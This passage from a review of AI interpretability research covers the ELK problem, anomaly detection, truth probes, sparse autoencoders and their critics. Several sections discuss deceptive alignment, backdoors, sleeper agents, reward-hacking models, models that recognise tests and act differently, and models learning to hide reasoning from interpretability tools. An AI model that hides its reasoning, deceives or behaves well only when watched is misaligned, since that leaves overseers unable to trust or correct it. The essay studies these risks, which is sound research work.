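The lists record what a handful of people thought others should work on, and funders could spend their money elsewhere. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $68.5 million on AI over the previous twelve months. One grant of $47 million went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, and another of $12 million went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Berkeley center produced the papers on clusters, but it was better known for research on learning human preferences.

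Interpretability was one of the three categories in Open Philanthropy's topic list for AI fellows, but listing a topic did not guarantee that anyone would work on it. Larks scanned the abstracts of papers by the fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019 and judged that more than half of these fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021. Larks judged relevance quickly and by personal standards, and Open Philanthropy had not intended the fellowship only for safety research.

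Donors who were convinced by the Circuits work also had few ways to act on it. Larks observed that a growing share of the best research was happening at companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where individual donations could make little difference.

Later surveys included more information about staff and funding. *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* estimates that one approach had about two full-time researchers and another had four to six. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin offered funding and staff numbers as a reasonable proxy for the size of each research agenda. Such figures would measure priority better than a score out of ten, but none of the four lists from 2020 and 2021 included them for interpretability.

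Opinion became more specific over time. Critch's list of exemplary papers leaned towards models that people could understand without reverse engineering. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later interview study from the research organisation FAR AI, respondents were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research.

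## How did interpretability fit into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

An AI system may come to know things about the consequences of its actions that people cannot check. In December, while Open Philanthropy was still accepting proposals, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train such a system to report what it knows, a problem they called ELK. Christiano and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center, whose post announcing the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

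An obvious way to elicit latent knowledge is to use interpretability to look inside the system and read what it knows. Christiano and his co-authors thought this was closely related to their own approach. But they wanted a way to train a model to answer honestly, and their report discusses interpretability only briefly.

### A diamond and a camera

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it. The system considers many sequences of actions. For each one, a network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. The system then carries out a sequence whose forecast people would rate highly.

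Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The forecast would look just as good as if the diamond were safe. Christiano and colleagues thought it was sensible to install more cameras, but they did not want to depend on them. They might not stop a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and the owner would be in an arms race with her own security system.

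However, if a robber is going to put a screen in front of the camera, the predictor can forecast the picture on the screen only if part of its computation reflects what the robber does. This is roughly what it means for the predictor to "know" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign of it was a part of the model's computation that reliably tracked a fact and helped the model predict well.

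"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposed adding a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on situations they understood, such as when a weak AI operated the vault and its attempts at tampering would be obvious. The researchers hoped the reporter would still answer honestly when a stronger AI did something that people could not follow.

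### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce a direct translator, which answers from the model's own knowledge. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of a few places where the diamond might be, such as the vault or a robber's bag. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond, works out which of those places it is in, and answers accordingly.

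The training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the sequence of actions. It gives that conclusion as its answer, even when the person would be wrong.

The two reporters would answer the question about the pedestal as follows:

| Case | Where the diamond is | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
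|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | On the pedestal | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious tampering | Stolen | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| Undetectable tampering | Stolen | It is there | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a reporter loses a point whenever its answer differs from the human label. On a thousand training examples from the first two rows, neither reporter loses a point, so the score does not favor the honest one. Their answers differ only when tampering is undetectable, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer.

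Adding examples of undetectable tampering to the training data would not help if people labelled them. They would answer "yes" when asked whether a stolen diamond was still there, so training would penalize the direct translator for correctly answering "no". Christiano and colleagues mostly set such labelling errors aside because they thought there were promising ways to reduce or tolerate them. But even with perfect labels, they had no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator.

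### Builder and breaker

They looked for a better method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it might produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is inconsistent or that training would produce the right reporter. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. In most of the examples, the predictor and the person both use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Christiano and colleagues did not think real networks would be so tidy. But a predictor could work this way, so a strategy that fails for such a predictor fails the test. The bad answer does have to be clearly wrong, and the question has to be a plain one that the model can interpret and has the information to answer correctly.

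In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers haven't considered. The observers will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates them will lose points. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a thorough human who checks all hundred. This reporter does well in training but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

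The builder might instead penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to match human concepts to parts of the predictor. The penalty helps as long as the shortest description of the direct translator is shorter than that of the human simulator. But a more detailed predictor can lengthen the translator's description without changing the simulator's. If the predictor represents people as arrangements of atoms, even "How many people are in the room?" may need a very long translation.

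Another idea was to penalise reporters that use results from late in the predictor's calculation. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas the direct translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers at this point that the diamond is safe finishes sooner than an honest one, but its answer is wrong if the robber then takes the diamond.

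This is a strict standard, and it may reject methods that would work well on real networks. Christiano and colleagues accepted this because they feared that methods suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to replace them. They could also test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

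### Where interpretability appears

Christiano and colleagues bring up mechanistic interpretability near the end of the main text, where they discuss why some people were optimistic about alignment. Some of these optimists seemed to think ELK would turn out to be easy, even for extremely capable systems. Simple training might generalise to hard questions, or researchers might find another strategy that worked in practice, such as mechanistic interpretability.

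Others expected ELK to become a problem eventually but thought developers could manage with weaker systems for a while. Developers would train these systems on tasks that people could break into pieces and check, perhaps using interpretability to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment. The weaker systems could then help solve alignment for stronger ones.

People who thought ELK would be easy hoped interpretability might reveal whether the diamond was safe. Those relying on weaker systems hoped it would help show whether the AI assistants were only pretending to cooperate. Christiano and colleagues attributed both hopes to other people. The Alignment Research Center's own "plan A" was to solve ELK in the worst case, so that nobody would have to depend on either.

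"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" explained how interpretability related to the problem in an appendix that cited the Circuits thread. In a simple case, researchers might find a neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room, and look at that neuron instead of training a reporter. They would still have to check that it did not represent whether a *human* thinks there is a diamond. They might be able to tell by studying its connections to other neurons, as Olah's team had done with the curve detectors.

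In the hard cases, a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity. Explaining where the network represents "diamond" might take more information than describing the whole predictor. With so much freedom, a reporter could in effect invent the structure researchers hoped to find, so they would need a rule for choosing between interpretations. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a complete version of such a rule would be a plausible solution to ELK. Developers could use it either to train a reporter or to automate interpretability.

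This is a good objection to assuming that looking inside a model will settle what it knows. Polysemanticity makes it stronger, since many neurons have no single meaning. But the objection concerns the worst case, and real networks might represent diamonds, people and cameras in ways that are much easier to find. Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts, or that some of their computation might be "quite alien" and have no short explanation.

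They also described what they would do if someone suddenly gave them a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters on different data and with different penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter would probably repeat what a human would think, so they would take seriously any alarm that no human would have raised. They would also use AI to improve the judgement of the people labelling the data.

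Interpretability is not on this list, which is a little surprising given how closely related they thought the two approaches were. They did say that for models that search for good plans themselves, they would use many techniques the report did not discuss. The list was probably more a summary of their own ideas than a ranking of every available method.

The idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues was closer to circuits. If a diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, a person expects it to still be there after 11. A direct translator's answers should fit this expectation because the predictor contains something corresponding to a lasting diamond. A human simulator's answers fit because it produces a story that a person would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use these different reasons to tell the two kinds of reporter apart. In an easy case, the reason might be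 a large weight between a neuron for "diamond at 10 minutes" and one for "diamond at 11 minutes", which is almost a circuit in Olah's sense. They said they did not yet know how to define a reason in general.

### Stored facts and hidden events

The interpretability text that Bergal and Beckstead had posted also included a question meant to get at a model's knowledge directly, about how language models store facts. Olah imagined a breakthrough in which one large family of neurons turned out to store factual knowledge, and researchers could describe the whole family with a few variables.

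But a stored fact is easier to look for than a hidden event. The Space Needle's location doesn't change, so a language model can store it in its weights. Whether someone has tampered with the vault's camera depends on the situation, so the predictor has to compute it each time. Knowing where a model stores facts would not necessarily show where or how the predictor represents the state of the camera.

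Meng and colleagues also knew where the Space Needle was, so they could check their findings. In ELK, the important cases are those where only the model has the answer.

Christiano and colleagues also had a different goal from Olah, who wanted explanations. They wanted answers, and thought the owner could manage without knowing how the tampering worked. She could reject the plan if the reporter's answer indicated that the video did not show what was really happening.

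These groups were not opposed to each other, though. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano had written that he was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier.

### A prize for better ideas

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to play builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. A proposal could win without solving ELK if it forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people the center might hire. At the time the center consisted of Christiano and Xu.

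In the first round, the center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end it had received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800. The winners included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Nate Thomas of Redwood, so the contest did not attract only newcomers.

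Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that an honest reporter should change its answers smoothly. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera more quickly in each of a series of thefts, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of video. What happens in the vault is almost the same as on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers might therefore favour honesty.

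The breaker replied that the predictor might not represent the world smoothly. If it stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to give very different answers for almost identical internal states, so the penalty would count against it.

Several entrants proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. The direct translator's answers contain information about what is really happening, so they should be useful. But a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. The center then imagined a reporter that hides its code in details no one can check, such as what is happening on the far side of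 the moon. It thought this counterexample required an additional pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to the better proposals.

Many entries used the predictor's internal activity, but mainly to decide what to reward or penalise. They did not require researchers to work out the predictor's algorithm in the way Olah's team had worked out the one for curves. The center was pleased with the quality of the entries and found several ideas new to it, though most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It did not find a solution that survived the game.

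### Looking for abnormal reasons

The Alignment Research Center's next approach had more in common with mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking for the "normal reason" that the diamond appears on camera. The researchers would start with examples in which the diamond appears because it is in the vault. They would look for an explanation of the predictor's forecasts in terms of its weights and inputs, then test whether the same explanation applied to a new forecast.

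Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but that explanation fails. The owner would only need to know that the usual explanation no longer applied, not what the robber had done.

In the center's notation, f(x) is a measure of the model's output on an input x, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. E[f] is the average of f over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

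f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms behind ordinary variation, and how much from something new. An unusual input is not necessarily a problem if the model handles it in the usual way. An ordinary-looking input could be one, if the model reaches its answer by an unfamiliar route.

The center hoped the same method would help with deceptive alignment. A deceptive model might predict accurately in training in order to survive, then later give false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Its decisions would pass through the same parts of the network in both cases, but its reasons would differ. Even a successful warning might come too late if shutting the system down then would itself cause a catastrophe.

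Backdoors offered a simpler test. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives the example of a system that opens a door for someone wearing particular jewellery. The center proposed that auditors recognise, when someone arrives wearing the jewellery, that the system is opening the door for an abnormal reason. It expected this to be far easier than discovering the jewellery in advance.

It also suggested tests on ordinary language models. For instance, when a character in a story answers a question wrongly, researchers could try to determine whether the model lacks the answer or predicts that the character would not know it. The words could be identical in both cases. The center thought such tasks would help interpretability researchers judge their progress, and that success would make their methods more likely to help with ELK.

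This gave interpretability a more definite role than it had in 2021. A researcher could now aim to separate two mechanisms behind the same output, which is narrower than understanding a whole network and easier to score. But the plan depended on a precise definition of an explanation, a method for applying it to a single case, and a way of finding explanations in large models. The center was still working on all three, and it thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible by any method.

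### Could interpretability experts train the reporter?

One response to the ELK report was that the problem amounts to automating either science or mechanistic interpretability, and that researchers should choose interpretability. If people reward a reporter only for answers they believe, it can learn to interpret the predictor's activity in whatever way makes those answers true. Even a reporter that translates faithfully, in a sense, might mistakenly take "diamond" to refer to something else in the predictor that was correlated with diamonds in training.

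The proposed remedy was to train the reporter on questions about pieces of the network. Interpretability experts would work out what each piece does, and the reporter would learn to give the same answers. Researchers would begin while the predictor was still simple, early in its training, and follow each new concept as it appeared.

This would at least give the reporter an incentive to use the network's structure. But the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts made, so it would again be a human simulator, this time simulating an interpretability researcher. The plan would also need experts who could interpret a large network, which nobody could do in 2021.

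It is also unclear whether ELK divides neatly into science and interpretability. Some strategies in the ELK report try to improve people's understanding of the world so that they can label harder cases. But the goal was for the model to report what it knows, and Christiano and colleagues did not count an honest mistake by the model as a failure. Their appendix made the more careful claim that training a reporter and interpreting a network involve the same problem of choosing between possible interpretations.

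### Experiments on language models

The vault was imaginary, but researchers could test real language models, which sometimes give false answers to questions they can answer correctly in other circumstances. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding, without labelled examples, a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones.

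The method uses pairs of opposites, such as "Paris is in France: yes" and "Paris is in France: no". It reads a probability of truth from the model's internal activity for each, p₁ and p₂, and searches for a direction that makes the following sum small:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes giving each statement a probability of one half. The two terms sum to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", but this only has to be settled once for the whole direction.

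Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. On average, it was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged a model to give wrong answers, which suggests that the method was not simply detecting the answer the model was about to output.

But this did not settle the problem of the two reporters. A well-informed person's beliefs are also mostly consistent, so a direction for "a person would say this is true" could score just as well. People already knew the answers to the test questions, and on such questions a direct translator and a human simulator agree. A model may also represent what a thief, a guard or some other observer believes, and researchers could mistake any of these beliefs for the model's own.

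The method was not mechanistic interpretability in Olah's strict sense either, because it finds a direction without explaining how the model computes or uses it. But it works on large models that nobody has reverse engineered. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes a project to build on the method. The group was concerned that asking a model what it thinks could be dangerous if the model had learned to deceive.

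In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a language model to keep a word secret. It played a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about the word but never saying it. The word did not appear in the training text or the prompts, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The researchers then tried to recover the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. To examine that activity, they used methods including sparse autoencoders and the "logit lens", which converts activity partway through a network into a prediction of the next word.

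Both questioning the model and using interpretability tools could recover the word. This shows more directly than the curve detectors did that interpretability tools can extract information a model has learned to withhold. But questioning also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. The secret was also a single familiar word, and the researchers could check their answer because they already knew it, whereas the owner of the SmartVault would have no way to check.

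## What were the objections to giving it priority, and how have they fared?

The Taboo experiment left open whether interpretability offers much that simpler methods don't. That question is now central to the debate over how much priority it deserves. In 2021, even sympathetic researchers had more basic doubts. They wondered whether anyone could extend the work on curve detectors to a model the size of GPT-3, whether neurons were the right things to study, and whether a model might learn to hide its reasoning.

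### From 50,000 parameters to billions

The curve circuit was tiny compared with GPT-3. A large enough workforce, or automation, might make it possible to explain a model of that size, but the explanation could still be too long for anyone to use. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate of the length in a comment under Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a long critique of the field. He guessed that human concepts could shrink an explanation to about a thousandth of the model's size at best. Explaining a model with a trillion parameters would then take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, which would take about five and a half years to read at 100 pages a day.

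Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubted that anyone could explain a large model briefly. If a paragraph could capture what terabytes of parameters do, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary also has to leave out the odd cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the ones that matter for safety. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* goes further, arguing that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there.

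These are good reasons not to expect an explanation that one person could remember in full, but an auditor may not need one. Programmers can look up the part of the Linux kernel they need without remembering all of it. Greenblatt allowed for this, since he wanted an explanation people could query.

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), Christiano wrote that the bottleneck was understanding rather than scale. Researchers almost never understood even a small piece of a network well, so it made little sense to worry that their methods would be slow on a large one. Once people could explain small pieces reliably, he thought there was a very good chance of automating the literal steps they took, efficiently enough for the largest models. He also expected each worked example to teach them something about networks in general. If computing power turned out to be the only obstacle,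 he expected very rapid progress.

He also said he would change his mind if researchers had explained many small circuits but the work was getting no easier and they were learning nothing general from it. In that case, he thought they should turn to scale.

Some of the automation now exists. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to work out what features meant. Labelling so many by hand would have been impractical. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. A label also describes only what a feature responds to, not how the network computes it or what later layers do with it.

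Researchers need circuits to explain how a model reaches an answer, and they have found far fewer circuits than features. Anthropic traced how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of such circuits, manually, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

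DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had a similar problem. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Interpretability has fared better on small networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. This is a clear example of the kind of unanticipated algorithm that Olah had wanted interpretability methods to be able to find.

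Greenblatt proposed the tougher test of explaining a randomly chosen part of a model. In 2023 he called the field's results "extremely bad", because the explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models even though researchers had chosen which parts to explain. He also criticized the work on curve detectors, where a hand-written version had recovered about half the lost performance. The first half is much easier to recover than the second, and he estimated that the hand-written version probably represented well under 10% of what training had built into those neurons.

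Christiano was right that people could automate some of the work. His larger bet, that thorough explanations of small pieces would come first and make everything else easier, has mostly not come true. He had worried that projects would move too early to larger models, where the most interpretable parts get easier to understand but the least interpretable parts get harder. Researchers have listed millions of features in a commercial model while most of its circuits remain unexplained, which looks a lot like what he was worried about.

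### If neurons are the wrong parts

If most neurons have no single meaning, researchers following the Circuits approach have nowhere to begin, and working faster doesn't help.

Christiano largely accepted this in 2021. He expected many neurons to be "complicated messes" of unfamiliar concepts, and doubted that asking what one neuron in a powerful system means made any more sense than asking what one transistor in a computer means. He replied that researchers could do without explanations of individual neurons and still try to write an algorithm that they fully understood and that performed as well as the network. He admitted that the vision results had been better than he would have predicted, so networks might stay simple for longer than he thought.

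Language models did not stay simple. Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers including Nanda and several Open Philanthropy grantees, concluded that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Individual heads also have several meanings.

The main answer to this problem has been the sparse autoencoder. Suppose the activity of a layer is a list x of 1,000 numbers. In a common design, the autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, of perhaps 16,000 numbers, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

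f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Researchers train W, D, b and c to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₆₀₀₀)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises using many entries of f at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If training goes well, only a few entries are above zero for any one input, and each entry stands for a direction in the original layer. In InceptionV1, where information about cars was spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs, an autoencoder might in principle give cars and dogs separate entries.

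The results were better than sceptics expected. Amodei cites a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. The features also affect behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Segerie, revisiting his critique for a forum review of 2023 posts, wrote that he was surprised at how well sparse autoencoders worked, because friends had tried the idea earlier and failed.

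In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether the features were useful for detecting when a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests, some disguised. A harmful request might be presented as role-play, for example, while a request that looked harmful might only ask how many words were in a nasty sentence. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 other examples, including disguises that had not appeared in training.

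They hoped that a classifier using only a few clean features would ignore accidental patterns and work better on new disguises. They compared it with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the layer's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new disguises.

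Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, also did significantly worse than one trained on the original x, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same thing over a range of datasets. Autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Earlier results had been encouraging, such as using features to find and remove bias in a classifier, but the paper points out that each came from a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, describe being "initially tricked" by promising results of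 their own, which disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare with.

These experiments are convincing about what they tested, but they gave the probe an advantage by supplying labelled examples. Researchers don't have such examples for the unknown safety problems that worried Olah, so a probe is little help with them, while an autoencoder can still be trained because it needs no labels.

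The closest thing to an unknown problem in these experiments was a fault in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed from autoencoder features that the harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently, such as in whether they ended in brackets, so a classifier could rely on formatting instead of harmfulness. They found the autoencoder helpful for this, but Kantamneni's group got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such faults.

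Google's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several. More fundamentally, Smith and colleagues weren't sure that models contain a true set of concepts for any method to find.

### Training a model to hide its reasoning

Suppose a developer has a tool that detects deceptive reasoning, and trains a model to lower the tool's reading. The model might stop reasoning deceptively, or it might continue in a form the tool can't detect. Both outcomes earn the same score, as in the problem of the two reporters. Segerie quotes a statement of this problem from a list of reasons for pessimism about AI: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

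Christiano had conceded the point in 2021, writing that if developers train models not to appear to think certain thoughts, the models will learn to hide those thoughts. He didn't know whether any interpretability technique could withstand that pressure. But developers who inspect a model without training on what they find still get a warning, and he thought a clear one would be very valuable, even if it might not be enough. Many other uses of interpretability would put less pressure on the tools. A model might also learn to hide its reasoning without such training, but he thought this could be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably see it happening. In the meantime, researchers could learn a great deal from weaker models.

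This is persuasive as long as developers resist the temptation to train away whatever the tool finds. It also assumes that there is something to find. Segerie cites an argument by Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at all. A robot that cleans factories doesn't plan what it would do in a jungle. Likewise, a model might behave well around overseers because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and start planning a betrayal only when it gets an opportunity, so an earlier inspection would find no plan.

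Some critics think it may be impossible in principle to find deception in a model's weights, because a network could hide it as thoroughly as a good code hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that the existence of such networks doesn't mean ordinary training produces them. Training finds a special kind of algorithm, probably not a maximally secretive one. That seems right and gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't provide a way to detect deception.

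Segerie preferred to monitor what models write as they work through a problem. He expected early dangerous systems to need written reasoning for any serious plan, and gave a probability of roughly 60% to a hypothesis along these lines. If so, a developer could monitor the text instead of analyzing the neurons.

The most relevant recent evidence is a method for reading what a model does not write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal activity is disposing it to say, now or later. If h is the activity at some layer, the lens calculates

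softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where J is a matrix that estimates how a small change in h would change the activity at the end of the model, U converts that activity into a score for every word or piece of a word, norm rescales it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers averaged J over a thousand texts, so that it would capture what the activity generally leads to and not what it does in one sentence.

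When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens produced "halfway" and "done" along the way, although neither word was in the request or the answer. They also tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". In the other, which had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored it, the words included "reward" and "bias".

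This supports Christiano's view that looking inside a model can produce a warning. It doesn't test his fear, because the lens was new and these models presumably hadn't been trained to evade it. Nanfack and colleagues had already shown with AlexNet that someone can deliberately fool one particular tool with little loss of accuracy. In his review, Segerie was very surprised by how well simple probes had caught "sleeper agents", models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. But he expected that an autoencoder trained only on text without the trigger would not reveal a feature for deception.

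Another of Gurnee's experiments bears on the same worry. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations eliminated most of the improvement, so they were contributing to it. But the experiment also showed that training on what a model would say can change what the lens shows. A developer could therefore make the readings look better unintentionally, and would have to check, as Gurnee's group did, that the model's behaviour depended on the representations shown in the lens.

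### Would it make anyone safer?

Safety researchers mostly assumed in 2021 that understanding a model would make it safer. Christiano's argument was modest. Besides the warning, he pointed out that interpretability often appeared in proposals for training safe AI, though he said nobody really knew which of those proposals would work.

Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through the proposed benefits of interpretability in 2023 and rejected nearly all of them. He mainly argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting.

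He also criticised the idea of listing a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would shoot someone or to one that recognises guns in photographs. Dangerous abilities such as hacking are built from many harmless parts, so inspecting the parts one at a time could miss them.

This is his best argument, and sparse autoencoders don't resolve it. Olah's own approach was supposed to, because a circuit shows what a network does with a feature. But that approach runs into the earlier problem of too few known circuits.

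Segerie also thought interpretability attracted too many people. At one training programme for aspiring safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's post. He replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. But he agreed that, based on Segerie's numbers, junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

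Rohin Shah, who had praised Olah's text in 2021, also replied under Segerie's post. He saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could build on. In a debate between AI systems, for example, one system might criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its arguments. He had become less excited about explaining circuits by hand and more excited about practical tasks, because researchers will fail at them if they don't understand the model.

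Segerie had warned that interpretability would help companies build more powerful models and that useful results might be too dangerous to publish, but in his later review he wrote that he was probably wrong about this. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a practical task with a realistic model. He no longer called auditing for deception out of reach, but said it was "much simpler" without interpretability.

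Hendrycks and Hiscott were harsher, calling the returns on a decade of research "roughly nonexistent". Some of their evidence is only loosely relevant to the 2021 priority. They cite maps of which parts of an image mattered to a network, which hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network's layers, but Olah's requirements had already excluded that kind of method. A result on BERT, an older language model, is more telling. Researchers found a neat pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron, but it vanished when they switched to a different dataset.

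They recommended representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining the weights behind them. Hendrycks had worked on this method. It still involves studying the inside of the model, so they were objecting to reverse engineering rather than to interpretability as a whole.

The best reply to all these critics would be an audit in which researchers used interpretability to find a serious fault that testing had missed. Amodei described an exercise at Anthropic that resembled Olah's auditing game. One team planted a fault in a language model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is progress from the work on a vision network that confused cats and dogs with rifles. But the fault was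 planted, and Amodei's account doesn't show that anyone needed the tools to find it.

Gurnee and colleagues provide a closer example. In tests of whether a model would behave badly, the lens sometimes produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. Good behaviour on tests is least informative when a model recognises them as tests, and in this case examining the model's internals helped.

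This evidence has weaknesses. Removing part of a model's activity produces a slightly different model, which might behave badly for some other reason. The tests were artificial, and most of the researchers' examples come from Anthropic's own systems. But a tester who saw only the original answers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, partly because it was disappointed with the progress, including its own. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had helped write Anthropic's first paper on transformers. The team now picks a practical task, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model. It first tries the simplest methods, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and uses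 more complicated tools only if those fail.

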